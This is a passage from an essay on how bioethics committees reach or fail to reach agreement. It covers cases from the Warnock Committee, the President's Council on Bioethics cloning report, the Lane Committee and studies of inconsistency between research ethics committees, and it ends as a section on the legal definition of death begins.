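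One proposed remedy is to separate the search for moral truth from policy advice, for example by publishing the two in different places. A committee can't easily do this, since its report usually has to contain both arguments and advice. But it could state which recommendations its members believe are right and which they regard only as the best available basis for a law.

### Signing the report

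The problem is most personal for a committee member who has to decide whether to sign a report she believes is wrong. The philosopher Dan Brock faced a similar problem on the staff of the President's Commission, when he had to draft its report on ending life-sustaining treatment. Brock and the commissioners agreed that doctors may stop treatment when a patient asks them to. Many commissioners believed this because they saw stopping treatment as letting someone die, which they considered much less serious than killing. Brock thought that difference had no moral importance.

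If Brock had convinced the commissioners, they might have decided that stopping treatment was as bad as killing and recommended against it. Accepting the better argument would then have led them to harm patients. Brock kept quiet and wrote the report on the commissioners' terms. He described his dilemma in a 1987 article, and Devolder and Douglas use the case as an example of a compromise that works only if it stays hidden.

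Brock's choice is easy to sympathise with, but the commissioners were supposed to examine the arguments, and he withheld one that he thought decisive. Readers of the report could not know that the man who drafted it rejected part of its reasoning.

Räikkä describes a judge who is personally convinced that a defendant is guilty, although the prosecution has not produced enough evidence of the right kind. She announces a verdict of "not guilty" and regrets it. She isn't lying, because everyone in the courtroom knows that the verdict means only that the prosecution has failed to prove its case. A committee's signatures could work the same way if the report explained that members were endorsing a policy and not necessarily every argument for it. Without that explanation, most readers will assume that the signatories believe the report.

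Archard's *Moral Compromise* (2012) distinguishes compromise with public agreement from compromise with public disagreement. A member who signs but says openly that she would have preferred a different rule does not deceive anyone. She also makes later writers less likely to mistake her signature for evidence, and she remains free to argue for change.

If a committee member believes that a recommendation will lead to the killing of innocent people, a note of dissent makes her honest about her view, but her signature still helps the recommendation become law. She then has to ask what would happen if she refused to sign. Signing is easier to defend if it secures a stricter rule than the others would have adopted without her, but hard to defend if her name only reassures the public.

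*Lessons from Lincoln* discusses judges who decide whether to publish a dissent by weighing the pros and cons, and warns that people who think this way will end up sacrificing their integrity. Each silence may be reasonable on its own, but after many of them nobody knows what the person believes. A committee member can protect herself by deciding before the bargaining starts what she will never sign.

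### How the losing side saw it

Much of what we know about these committees comes from their chairs and supporters. In *The Acceptable Face of Philosophy*, Archard interprets Mary Warnock's change of vocabulary as a shift in aim towards recommendations that the government, Parliament and the public would accept. But a recommendation can be acceptable to the public as a whole and still be a defeat for the people who opposed it.

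Marshall's recollection that there was "no dragooning" is therefore valuable, but he was praising how Warnock ran the meetings. A person can think he had a fair hearing and still think the result was wrong.

Benjamin, by contrast, helped write the organ-sharing committee's principles and called the result fair. The principles gave benefit and fairness equal weight, so members on either side could find their main concern in the text.

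Outside the committee room, some British opponents of embryo research now defend the fourteen-day limit against proposals to extend it. Their complaints, such as Calum MacKellar's that Britain bans only what is useless, suggest that they have not come to accept the limit as partly their own. They may defend it simply because they consider the likely alternative worse. It would be stronger evidence of acceptance if they ever had the votes for a complete ban and chose to keep the limit.

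## What is settled when a committee votes or publishes its disagreement?

A committee member who cannot in good conscience sign a report can vote against it. Voting lets a divided committee finish its work, but Dan Brock thought it was a strange way to answer a moral question. A city can decide by majority whether to build a park, because it is reason enough that most people want one. But it would be odd, Brock wrote, for an ethics commission to announce that it had found, by six votes to five, that patients have a moral right to refuse life-sustaining treatment. If one of the six changed her mind, the result would flip, but no patient would have lost a right. Brock concluded that only the quality of the arguments can settle such a question.

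A vote might still be evidence about which arguments are better. If eleven members judge a yes-or-no question independently, and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right about three times in four. But a vote of six to five is weak evidence even on these assumptions. Five votes on each side cancel out, so the majority is no more likely to be right than a single member. A vote of nine to two would raise the chance from 60 to about 94 per cent. On moral questions, nobody can check whether members are right 60 per cent of the time, and a minister who chooses them for their different outlooks partly determines the result.

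A vote is better at settling what a committee will do than what is right, because it gives the losing members a reason to go along with the decision but no new reason to believe in it. As Benjamin argued, members who agree beforehand to abide by a vote can fairly present the result as the whole committee's. Caws (1991), in *Committees and Consensus*, adds that people who accept a voting procedure consent to its outcome, even if they don't like it or think it right.

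A vote can also reflect members' views more honestly than agreement does. Caws cites Harold Sackman's critique of the Delphi technique, in which experts fill in a questionnaire, see a summary of everyone's answers and then fill it in again. Sackman observed that by the third or fourth round even die-hards tend to give in to spare everyone another tedious round. Readers would learn more from a recorded vote of eight to three than from unanimity reached in that way.

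### How a committee can contradict itself

Suppose three committee members have to decide whether scientists may clone human embryos for research. They agree to allow it if and only if cloning is likely to lead to important treatments and using early embryos this way is morally permissible.

| | Important treatments likely? | Permissible to use early embryos? | Allow the research? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
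| Anna | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member is consistent. But if they vote on all three questions, their report will say that the research is useful and permissible and that the law should forbid it, even though they agreed that the first two points were enough to allow it.

The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described this problem in courts with several judges. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that it extends beyond majority voting. They considered procedures that work for any combination of consistent views the members might hold, give every member the same influence, and treat all propositions alike, deciding each one only by what members think of it. No such procedure can guarantee a set of group judgments that is complete, is consistent and includes everything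 that follows from it. This holds for any group of two or more people who must judge two separate propositions and whether both are true.

Later theorists varied the conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* describes one version that drops the demand for equal influence and requires only that the group accept whatever its members unanimously accept. On a rich enough set of questions, the only procedure that meets these conditions is to let one member decide everything.

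A committee that wants to avoid contradicting itself therefore has to disregard the majority's view on either the premises or the conclusion. Anna, Ben and Carla would allow the research if they voted on the premises and accepted whatever follows, but would forbid it if they voted only on the conclusion.

Voting on the premises suits a committee that has to explain itself, because its published reasons will support its recommendation and outsiders can challenge them one by one. It also seems closer to Brock's view that arguments should decide moral questions. But it can produce a recommendation that nobody wants. List and Pettit imagine three workers deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They will do it only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and they can bear the loss of pay. Each worker rejects a different premise, so each premise passes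 by two votes to one, and the workers buy a guard that all three oppose.

Members may also disagree about what counts as a premise. Someone who is certain that cloning embryos is wrong may infer from that that one of the arguments for cloning them must be faulty. Voting on the conclusion avoids this difficulty and respects what members want done, but it leaves the committee without a shared reason to give. Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*, notes that legal scholars have found no clear-cut solution for courts, and that expert committees face the same choice.

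Pluralist committees often vote on recommendations and let members give their own reasons, much as the National Commission did when it printed two alternative justifications for its rules on children. Such a committee avoids contradicting itself because it never claims to have reasoned as a group.

Another remedy is to require more than a bare majority. With two premises and a conclusion, the committee should adopt a judgment only if more than two-thirds of its members accept it, which means at least twelve votes in a committee of seventeen. Suppose more than two-thirds accepted each of the three judgments in the bottom row of the table. Fewer than a third would then reject each one, so at least one member would have to accept all three. That is impossible, because the three judgments are inconsistent together and we assumed that every member is consistent. The drawback of this rule is that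 the committee will often reach no judgment.

### A council that did not have to agree

In August 2001 President George W. Bush announced limits on federal funding for embryonic stem cell research and a plan for a new advisory body, the President's Council on Bioethics. In his executive order (Federal Register, 2001), he told the Council to set out the competing moral positions on each issue and freed it from any "overriding concern to find consensus". The Council, first chaired by Leon Kass, began with human cloning, in which scientists put the nucleus of a body cell into an egg to make an embryo. They can then take stem cells from the embryo, which destroys it, or someone could try to implant it and produce a child.

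The members first had to agree on what to call these two uses, which people had been calling "therapeutic" and "reproductive" cloning. Opponents objected that the first kind was hardly therapeutic for the embryo, and supporters found that the word "therapeutic" did not make the public like cloning any better. Gilbert Meilaender, a Christian ethicist who served on the Council, describes the argument in *On Bioethics in Public*, published in The New Atlantis. A National Academies report had called the two procedures "very different". Meilaender asked Irving Weissman, the Stanford researcher who had chaired the committee that drafted it, how anyone in the laboratory could tell a cloned embryo made for one purpose from one made for the other. Weissman answered that the purpose was what mattered, as with a rifle, which is the same whether its owner means to shoot a person or a target.

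The Council settled on "cloning-to-produce-children" and "cloning-for-biomedical-research". These terms are clumsy, but they name the same act by its two purposes, so people on either side could use them without conceding anything, as they never could with "pre-embryo".

In President's Council on Bioethics' *Human Cloning and Human Dignity* (2002), the seventeen members who took a position recorded their views as follows.

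| Purpose of cloning | Permit now, with regulation | Moratorium | Ban |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To produce children | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| For biomedical research | 7 | 3 | 7 |

No option for research had a majority. The seven members who wanted a ban then joined the three who wanted a moratorium, and these ten recommended a permanent ban on cloning to produce children and a four-year moratorium on cloning for research. The other seven recommended the same permanent ban, but would have let research go ahead under licence, with a suggested limit of fourteen days. Supporters of the research complained in ASCB's *Bioethics Council Releases Mixed Cloning Report* (2002) of "last minute maneuvering" by its opponents. (ASCB is the American Society for Cell Biology, and one of its former presidents, Elizabeth Blackburn, was among the seven.)

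There may well have been manoeuvring, but the moratorium was also the only option that could defeat both of the others, even though it was the first choice of only three members. It lay between permission and a ban, and it beat permission by ten votes to seven. It would have beaten a ban by the same margin if the members who wanted to permit the research preferred a delay to a permanent ban, as they surely did.

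The ten supported the moratorium for different reasons. Francis Fukuyama and Rebecca Dresser did not oppose the research in principle but wanted more public debate and a system of regulation first. Members who thought nobody should ever create an embryo in order to destroy it saw the moratorium as a step in the right direction. Accepting it was a concession for them, so it was a compromise among the ten. The ten also described it as a compromise between the two sides of the national debate, but the seven supporters of research never agreed to it. One of them, Janet Rowley, said the moratorium would mean four more years of ignorance.

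Meilaender notes that everyone could claim a victory. Ten members wanted to stop the research for now, and ten opposed a permanent ban. Bush himself wanted a permanent ban. CBS News' headline, *Bush Advisers Reject Cloning Ban*, described the second majority. Many people outside the Council felt they had lost anyway. In Christianity Today's *Cloning*, Ken Connor of the Family Research Council, a conservative Christian group, called a moratorium better than nothing but lamented that most of the Council could not tell right from wrong. PBS (2002) reported that the president of the Biotechnology Industry Organization said the advice could be devastating for patients.

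The Council could only advise. The House of Representatives had passed a ban on both kinds of cloning in 2001, but Congress as a whole could not agree. Nearly everyone wanted to outlaw cloning babies, but opponents of cloning research would not accept a bill that left the research legal, and its supporters would not accept one that banned it. The ten members hoped that a moratorium would break this impasse, but Congress enacted neither of the Council's proposals during the Council's lifetime. The ban on cloning babies, which all seventeen members supported, did not become federal law either. Abram and Wolf had argued that a commission without power must be close to unanimous to have any effect. The Council was unanimous about this ban, but it failed because legislators tied it to the research question, on which they could not agree.

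The moral argument continued. After President Barack Obama relaxed the limits on stem cell funding in March 2009, ten sitting members of the Council published their objections, according to BioEdge. In June the White House dismissed the whole Council, about three months before its term ended. A press officer said that it had been "a philosophically leaning advisory group" and that the new administration wanted practical options.

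### Agreeing about the disagreement

The members of the President's Council on Bioethics also agreed unanimously to submit the report as "a fair and accurate reflection" of their views and of the state of the question. One chapter presents the moral cases for and against cloning for research, each as strongly as the members could make it, and fourteen members added personal statements. Baruch Brody had wanted the earlier President's Commission to treat justice in health care in much the same way.

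The political theorists John Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer have a name for agreement of this sort. Dryzek and Niemeyer (2006), in *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals*, call it meta-consensus and distinguish three forms:

- Normative meta-consensus is agreement that the values in dispute are legitimate, without agreement on which should come first.
- Epistemic meta-consensus is agreement that the disputed factual beliefs are credible and relevant.
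- Preference meta-consensus is agreement on which options are acceptable, or on how to arrange them, for example along a scale from the least to the most restrictive.

Their main example is the Bloomfield Track, a road through a rainforest in northern Australia. One group put the needs of the local community first and wanted to keep the road open. A second put the environment first and wanted to close it. A third also put the environment first but wanted to keep the road open, because its members thought tourism would lead more people to care about the forest. The second and third groups disagreed mainly about the effects of the road, so evidence might have led them to agree. Someone who looked only at the votes would have put the third group with the first.

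Arranging the options on a scale can also prevent voting cycles, in which one majority prefers option A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A, so no option beats both of the others. Such a cycle cannot occur with an odd number of voters if each has a favourite point on the same scale and likes options less the further they lie from it on either side. The cloning votes fit this pattern, which is why the moratorium could beat both its rivals.

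Meta-consensus can sometimes lead to a policy. In Colorado, between 60 and 70 people met to advise the state on HIV and AIDS. They included gay activists and fundamentalist Christians who had campaigned against legal protection for gay people. The activists wanted AIDS treated as a public health issue, while the Christians insisted that it was a moral one. Neither side persuaded the other, but they eventually agreed in writing that prevention methods should suit the range of moral perspectives in a community. They accepted a programme with moral education in schools and sexually explicit material for gay men, though each side still objected to one of these measures. Dryzek and Niemeyer stress that the two sides did not have to respect each other's identity, only to accept that the other's values had a place in public policy.

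The Colorado agreement worked because the state could do both things at once. A legislature cannot both permit and forbid the cloning of embryos for research, and recognising an opponent's values does not settle which it should do. The Council's members had a fair amount of meta-consensus but still wanted different laws. The seven who favoured research wrote of the special respect owed to embryos, and the ten who favoured a moratorium acknowledged the value of medical science.

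Doing nothing was also a policy, and it favored one side because privately funded scientists could go on cloning embryos wherever state law allowed it. The Council itself warned that failing to ban cloning to produce children would amount to tacit permission. A committee that only describes a disagreement leaves the status quo in place, so people who think the status quo is gravely wrong have little reason to value the description.

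Meilaender nevertheless defends the Council's approach, because its first job was to educate the public and it helped people develop "the rare ability actually to understand a disagreement". He fears that committees in search of practical policies will leave out the deepest questions. Cathleen Kaveny, a Notre Dame professor writing in Commonweal, doubts this. She admired several of the Council's reports but thought that it mostly pitted secular liberals against religious conservatives. She also points out that practical problems can improve moral thinking. Catholic hospitals developed new ideas about when an institution becomes complicit in someone else's wrongdoing when they had to work with partners that did not share their rules.

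The best evidence for Meilaender's view comes from a report the Council published in 2005. Researchers wanted cells that could develop into almost any tissue, and opponents objected to destroying embryos to get them. The Council examined four proposals for obtaining such cells without destroying an embryo. One was to return ordinary body cells to an earlier state, which is roughly what scientists later did. The report may have done little to bring this about. But it started from an exact account of what each side wanted, as Mary Parker Follett had advised, and this account showed which discoveries would ease the conflict. A new source of cells could weaken the claim that scientists needed cloned embryos, though it could not settle whether using them was wrong.

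A clear account of a disagreement is therefore an achievement if people on each side recognise their own position in it and it shows what could change their minds or satisfy them. The Council's report largely meets both conditions. But such an account is a poor substitute for a decision when somebody has to act straight away.

### Two years on blood transfusions

Jehovah's Witnesses refuse blood transfusions because they believe God forbids them. In the 1980s the bioethicist Ruth Macklin watched a hospital ethics committee try to write a policy for such patients, and she described the effort in *The Inner Workings of an Ethics Committee* (1988). The committee could not agree about pregnant women. According to Benjamin, some members thought a pregnant Witness had the same right to control her body as any other adult Witness. Some doctors regarded the fetus as a second patient and said they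 could not in good conscience let the woman refuse blood that would save her life.

The members argued for two years and changed their position many times before reluctantly giving up on a rule. They decided to describe the competing principles and leave the choice to the patient and her doctor.

That division of labour would be sensible if patients and doctors usually agreed, but the hospital needed a policy for cases in which the woman refuses a transfusion and her doctor cannot accept it. The committee had left these disputes to the patient and her doctor. If it had voted, both would have known in advance what the hospital would do, even though the vote would not have shown who was right. Members who were unwilling to vote on the principle might still have agreed on a procedure, such as asking women about transfusion early in pregnancy and finding a willing doctor for anyone who refuses.

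Later cases show how much can depend on who decides. BioEdge reported that a pregnant 28-year-old woman with leukaemia in Sydney refused all blood products and her doctors respected her decision. The fetus died in the womb, and she died several days later. In *Beliefs and blood transfusions*, Dahlmann describes a Dublin hospital that went to court over a mother's refusal. The judge held that the interests of her newborn child came first and authorised the treatment. At Macklin's hospital, a description of the competing principles would have fit either outcome, and a woman who arrived bleeding at night could not have known which to expect.

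## How far do the choice of members, chair and remit decide the result?

Critics of ethics commissions suspect that governments appoint members who already largely agree, and that the agreement they later announce existed before the first meeting. A hospital that wanted a unanimous policy on pregnant Jehovah's Witnesses could have done this by appointing only people who already agreed about the fetus.

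The philosopher H. Tristram Engelhardt pressed this charge harder than anyone, notably in *Consensus Formation* (2002). His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People in a large society rank basic moral values in incompatible ways, and no argument that is neutral between these rankings can show which is correct.
2. A committee that reproduced the full range of views would rarely agree on anything controversial.
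3. Officials want advice they can use, so they appoint people whose views are close enough for agreement, choose a chair who can manage them, and keep the most divisive subjects off the agenda.
4. The members then agree.
5. Officials present this agreement as what thoughtful people in general believe, and use it to justify a law that binds everyone.

If Engelhardt is right, we can learn a good deal from a unanimous report about how the members were chosen, but very little about morality or public opinion. He thought that when people share no moral outlook, a policy can get its authority only from the permission of those it affects.

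A reader can reject the first step, which is a large claim about moral philosophy, and still worry about the third and fifth. Those two steps are a particular problem for Martin Benjamin's defence of consensus. Benjamin wanted committees to consider every reasonable position, but somebody has to decide which positions are reasonable, and in practice that is often whoever appoints the members.

The fourth step is less reliable than Engelhardt suggests. A British minister chose all sixteen members of the Warnock Committee, but seven dissented from some part of its proposals on embryo research. Members also change their minds. When the President's Commission began work on life-sustaining treatment, some commissioners believed doctors must never withdraw it. They changed their view after starting from a point everyone accepted, that patients may refuse treatment that would do them no good by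 their own standards.

Complaints about selection are still common. The anti-abortion campaign group SPUC objects in *A Response to the Scottish Abortion Law Review* (2026) to the expert group that reviewed Scotland's abortion law. It says that most members were medical professionals whose work or research related directly to providing abortions. It names two who chair the association of Scottish abortion providers, and others who had publicly called for wider access. SPUC is a party to the dispute, but anyone can check these affiliations. How much they matter depends on what the group was deciding. People who run abortion clinics know better than most how a rule would work in a clinic, but this gives them no special authority on whether the fetus has a claim to protection.

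Membership can also make a result fairly predictable. When President Bush's bioethics council was new, the journalist Ronald Bailey read what he could find of its members' writings and, according to The New Atlantis, predicted a vote of at least ten to eight against cloning embryos for research. The council eventually voted ten to seven for a moratorium. Individual members may have changed their minds in both directions, but after months of hearings the balance was still close to Bailey's forecast. His forecast also counts against the bioethicist Arthur Caplan's description of the members as "a council of clones", since a stacked council would not have split so evenly.

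### Which questions a commission asks

In *Playing God?* (2002), the sociologist John Evans traced the American debate over human genetic engineering from 1959 to 1995, using citations to identify the most influential authors. In the early years theologians were prominent, and people argued about ends, such as whether human beings should try to redesign their own species at all. Later, professional bioethicists took over much of the debate. They tended to assume a short list of ends, such as respecting patients' choices and avoiding harm, and to ask whether a technique served those ends.

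Evans thinks government commissions did much to cause this change. Officials wanted advice they could defend to people of any religion, and a few standard principles met that need. Brown (2009), in *Three Ways to Politicize Bioethics*, adds that applying standard principles spares experts the slow work of deliberating with a divided and emotional public. A commission whose members are trained to use those principles will naturally treat the questions the principles can answer as the important ones.

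One of Evans's examples began in 1980, when America's main Protestant, Jewish and Catholic organisations warned President Carter of "fundamental dangers" in genetic engineering. The President's Commission took up the subject and published *Splicing Life* in 1982. As Evans reads the report, the commissioners turned a worry about what human beings should aim at into more manageable questions about consequences. The report calmed some of the wilder fears and proposed ways for government agencies to monitor the work. But it addressed the question of whether people should take control of their own evolution mainly by discussing the risks of trying.

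Evans also makes a stronger claim about motives. As Gilbert Meilaender summarises it in The New Atlantis, the change was deliberately made to protect scientists from public oversight, by having advisory commissions oversee them instead of elected legislatures. The history of the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects only partly supports this. Congress set it up to restrain researchers, and its members rejected the medical paternalism then common among doctors. But they agreed that local review boards should oversee research, and researchers usually hold a majority on those boards.

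The more modest claim that the narrowing was not inevitable has better support. Bush's council worked in the same diverse country, but he instructed it to explore competing moral views, and its members spent much of their time discussing ends. Meilaender sat on the council, so he has an obvious interest in preferring its approach. Still, the change shows that a president can widen the debate by changing the instructions and the members.

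### Reviewing a law without its principles

A committee's remit can produce agreement even among people who disagree deeply. The Abortion Act 1967 legalised abortion in Britain if two doctors agreed that certain grounds applied. Critics attacked the Act almost as soon as it came into force, and in 1971 the government appointed a committee under a judge, Elizabeth Lane. According to Wellcome Collection's *Papers of the Committee on the Workings of the Abortion Act*, its task was to examine how the Act worked "without looking at its underlying principles".

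The committee considered several complaints. Women with money could get an abortion easily, while others struggled to get one from the National Health Service. More and more women were coming from abroad for abortions. Some people also claimed that private clinics were profiteering and that discrimination was putting doctors off careers in gynaecology.

Members who thought abortion wrong and members who thought it a woman's right could both dislike most of these things, such as clinics exploiting frightened patients. They could agree on inspections and licences without discussing the fetus, because their remit excluded that subject.

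The Lane Committee's three-volume *Report of the Committee on the Working of the Abortion Act* (1974) made 51 recommendations, according to Hansard (1977), and unanimously supported the Act, which surprised people on every side. *Abortion Policy and Politics on the Lane Committee of Enquiry, 1971–1974* (Wivel, 1998) uses documents and interviews to explain this unanimity. At first, only a majority of members thought that the Act was humane and that its problems called for better regulation rather than a new law. The others later came to agree. Wivel credits much of this change to a few persuasive members of the majority, especially those most concerned with the psychological and social side of women's lives.

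The remit therefore explains only part of the result. It made unanimity possible by removing the question on which the members were least likely to agree, but they still disagreed at the start and had to be persuaded.

What happened next fits Engelhardt's fifth step rather well. In Hansard (1975), the health minister, David Owen, agreed with the committee's general conclusions and said the gains from the Act had "clearly outweighed the disadvantages". Wivel describes the report as an enduring endorsement of the Act. But a person who believes abortion kills a child would count every abortion as a disadvantage, and the committee could not, under its instructions, consider whether that person was right. Parliament had answered that question in 1967, and it was reasonable to tell a committee not to reopen it, but less reasonable to treat the committee's report as fresh moral support for Parliament's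 answer.

The report did not end the argument either. A select committee of MPs soon reviewed the Act again and published two more reports in 1976.

The Warnock Committee's instructions also excluded abortion, but with much less effect. Its members still had to decide what scientists could do to embryos, so they had to ask how much an early embryo matters. The exclusion made their meetings easier by sparing them an argument over the abortion law, but it did not remove the belief that divided John Marshall from the majority. Terms of reference produce agreement most easily when they take the disputed premise as given, as Lane's did. If they only exclude a neighbouring subject, the same dispute is likely to arise within the subject that remains.

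### The chair and the wish to agree

A chair can influence a committee's decision without arguing for any option. In a voting cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, a chair who wants A can hold a vote between B and C, which B wins, and then put B against A. A chair who wants C can start with A against B, which A wins, and then put A against C. The order decides the winner even though everyone votes honestly. A chair could also decide the outcome for Anna, Ben and Carla by choosing whether they vote on the premises or on the conclusion.

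Chairs mostly influence committees in more ordinary ways than this. Mary Warnock helped her committee by postponing difficult points until people had calmed down, but she also pressed her own view of surrogacy and regretted it. In interviews described in *Critical Analysis of Assessment Studies of the Animal Ethics Review Process*, members of Swedish committees on animal research reported that hierarchies among members shaped their meetings. A layperson facing several professors may hesitate to say that an argument makes no sense. The committees' traditions also affected their decisions.

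The pressure can also come from the group. In 1972 the psychologist Irving Janis described "groupthink", in which members of a close-knit group value agreement so much that they stop testing their own plans. His best-known example was President Kennedy's advisers, who kept quiet about their doubts before the disastrous Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. Later researchers found only mixed support for his full theory, but people do keep quiet in groups. Experiments also suggest that people who already agree tend to become more extreme after talking to one another.

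Ethics commissions have a special reason to worry about this, because they have no power and gain influence by being unanimous. A lone dissenter knows that her objection may leave the whole report without effect.

Groupthink and persuasion are hard to tell apart afterwards. The Lane Committee moved from a majority to unanimity, which we would expect whether the majority had the better arguments or the others grew tired of holding out. It would help to know whether the late converts could give their own reasons, and whether they still agreed a few years later.

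A committee's membership also depends on who appoints it. President Carter appointed all eleven original members of the President's Commission, and President Reagan filled eight vacancies. A government can also close a committee, as the Obama White House did with Bush's council. France's national ethics committee, which has published more than 120 reports, was made permanent in 1983, and presidents of different parties have replaced its members gradually as each member's term ended. But permanence alone does not remove political influence, because someone still chooses the replacements.

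### The same case before different committees

Researchers have given identical cases to several ethics committees smaller than the Warnock Committee. These studies come close to testing the effect of membership, because committees in the same system work from the same paperwork and much the same rules. Nobody ran a similar test of the Warnock Committee by appointing a second one to see whether it would also choose a fourteen-day limit.

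The most realistic test used a real trial for premature babies. Some doctors stop milk feeds during a blood transfusion and others continue them, and nobody knows which is safer. Gale, Hyde and Modi planned to compare the two practices by enrolling every eligible baby unless a parent objected. *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial* (2016) describes how they sent the same application, with the national regulator's help, to twelve British committees whose members did not know that other committees had it.

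Nine committees raised concerns about the opt-out consent. The researchers sent standard written replies to their questions, and of the twelve committees, nine eventually approved the trial and three rejected it. One of the three said it did not recognise the concept of opt-out consent and called it "recruitment without consent". Two committees chosen at random from the twelve would have reached opposite decisions about 41 per cent of the time (27 of the 66 possible pairs). A British trial normally goes to only one committee, so applicants never learn what another would have decided. Gale and colleagues advise researchers who think a refusal is unjustified to try a different committee.

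Angell, Sutton and colleagues, in *Consistency in Research Ethics Committee decision-making*, used more cases and fewer committees. Over a year, three committees in the English Midlands reviewed the same 18 applications and reached different decisions on seven.

This sounds better than it is, because most decisions were "provisional", meaning that the committee wanted changes or more information. Any two committees agreed about 76 per cent of the time, counting the single outright approval as provisional, but committees deciding at random in the same proportions would have agreed about 66 per cent of the time. The kappa statistic, which measures agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, is therefore (76 − 66) / (100 − 66), or about 0.29. With only 18 applications, the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from just below 0 to 0.73.

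Results from the United States were worse. For *Reliability of protocol reviews for animal research*, Plous and Herzog (2001) took three recent proposals from each of 50 committees that review animal experiments and had a second committee judge each one. The two committees agreed no more often than chance would predict. When one rejected a proposal, the other usually approved it. Second reviews tended to be harsher, perhaps because the reviewers knew about the study, but according to *Consistency of judgements on animal research protocols* this did not fully explain the disagreement.

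Committees differ even more in their reasons. *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review* (Trace and Kolstoe, 2017) examined two exercises in which English committees knowingly reviewed the same application. In the first, on a Chinese herbal treatment for urinary infections, nine committees gave a provisional opinion and six an unfavourable one. They raised 130 separate points, of which only eight were shared by at least half the committees. In the second, on boxes meant to make it safer for babies to sleep beside their parents, the split was fifteen to five, and 14 of 87 points were shared as widely.

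Trace and Kolstoe scored each committee by the proportion of its points that more than half the other committees had also raised. They included the premature-baby trial, for a total of 47 reviews. Only one committee scored above 0.5, and the averages for the three exercises were 0.23, 0.35 and 0.32. Many of the unshared points were minor, such as the wording of a leaflet. But it was often unclear from the minutes why similar discussions ended in different verdicts.

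A Norwegian study suggests how membership affects the result. In *What is happening during case deliberations in clinical ethics committees?*, Pedersen, Akre and Førde gave nine hospital committees 25 minutes to discuss the invented case of a 55-year-old man who was dying of lung cancer and wanted doctors to try to restart his heart if it stopped. His medical team thought this would be useless and might break his ribs.

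One committee advised against resuscitation, one would have attempted it, and one would have allowed only an electric shock. Another said it needed more information. Four others reached no agreement, and the last never discussed whether to write a do-not-resuscitate order.

Many members saw no harm at first in doing what the patient asked, since he would die anyway. Doctors with relevant experience then pointed out that he might survive unconscious on a ventilator, and the discussion turned to dignity and the use of intensive care. Committees were more inclined to accept the medical team's account when no such doctor was present. In every committee some members were absent, and many doctors had to leave early. So even if a committee's list of members looks well balanced, the group that discusses a case may not be.

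National guidance does not remove these differences between committees. *Methodological challenges in European ethics approvals for a genetic epidemiology study* describes how committees across Europe and in Israel reviewed one study of the genetics of sepsis. Italy and Israel both had national guidance, but in each country some hospitals got approval and others did not.

Together, the British studies suggest that changing the members would change the verdict in a substantial minority of contested cases, but they do not show how much of this variation comes from moral outlook. Angell and colleagues point out that committees may differ because their members hold different moral views, which might be acceptable or even desirable, or because somebody was careless. Even perfect consistency would not answer Engelhardt's criticism, because committees that all recruited the same kind of person could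 agree with one another and still overlook the same objection.

### What might help

Nobody can appoint a committee from a neutral position. Meilaender argues that professional bioethicists have moral commitments like anyone else, and that deciding whose good counts is properly a political question. Leon Kass, who chaired Bush's council, called it a political body "in the best sense of the term". If that is right, the selection of members is open to objection only if it left out a serious view or if the public could not see how it was made.

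Readers can look up what members had written before their appointment, as Bailey did, and compare the objections in the evidence with those the report answers. Brown wants councils to add to public debate without dominating it, and wants people to be able to contest government decisions based on the councils' advice. On this view, a slanted committee does less damage if its critics can answer it before Parliament votes.

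Janis suggested asking a committee member to argue against the plan, and the evidence favours choosing someone who really disagrees with it. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared groups that included a real dissenter with groups in which someone played the part. Real dissent led people to think of more original ideas, so a minister would do better to appoint an actual opponent than to ask a supporter to pretend. Robert Turtle's sincere reservations, for example, led the National Commission to add safeguards to its rules on children.

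The case for open meetings is more mixed. American advisory commissions normally have to meet in public, which encourages members to get their facts right and to speak so that outsiders can follow. But it may also make them less willing to disagree. In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008), Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found that members of the committee that sets American interest rates voiced less disagreement with the chairman after they learned in 1993 that transcripts of their meetings would become public. Interest rates are not a moral question in the usual sense, but members of an ethics committee probably have much the same fear of looking foolish on the record.

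Better procedure may reduce carelessness. Pedersen and colleagues thought that discussions became more systematic when committees followed a simple list of steps and wrote on a blackboard, although one chair made matters worse by using an unfamiliar and complicated method. They studied only nine committees and had no control group. Letting a committee question the people whose plans it is judging probably helps too. In the premature-baby trial, written answers from the researchers persuaded most of the committees that had doubts about opt-out consent.

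Recording dissent is valuable mainly when officials use a committee's report. A minister, for example, will find it harder to claim that thoughtful people agree on embryo research if seven of the sixteen members have printed their objections at the back. There is little evidence that recording dissent improves the committee's decisions.

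## Why did agreement on the definition of death last, and then stall?

The American legal definition of death has lasted for more than forty years, though even a committee with well-chosen members and a good chair can reach an agreement that fails within a few. Lawyers and doctors recently tried and failed to replace the definition, and their attempt shows why it has lasted and where it is weak.

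For most of history, doctors did not have to decide whether death meant the loss of heart function or of brain function, because one soon followed the other. The brain dies without the blood the heart pumps, and a person whose brain has stopped working cannot breathe, which soon stops the heart. By the 1960s, however, hospitals had patients who were deeply unconscious and could not breathe for themselves, but whose hearts kept beating because mechanical ventilators supplied the air.

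### From Harvard to the Uniform Act

In 1968 a Harvard committee chaired by the anaesthetist Henry Beecher proposed that doctors treat permanently comatose patients as dead if they had no brainstem reflexes, could not breathe unaided and showed no electrical activity in the brain. In *Defining Death Anew*, Clinton (2025) shows that the committee's reasons were mainly practical. These patients were a burden on their families and used up hospital resources. In the late 1960s there was no accepted way to take a living patient off a ventilator, but doctors could stop treatment once they had declared the patient dead. The change also helped transplant surgeons, who get better organs from a body in which the blood is still flowing. The Institute of Medicine later complained that the committee had confused a medical criterion for permanent coma with a definition of death.

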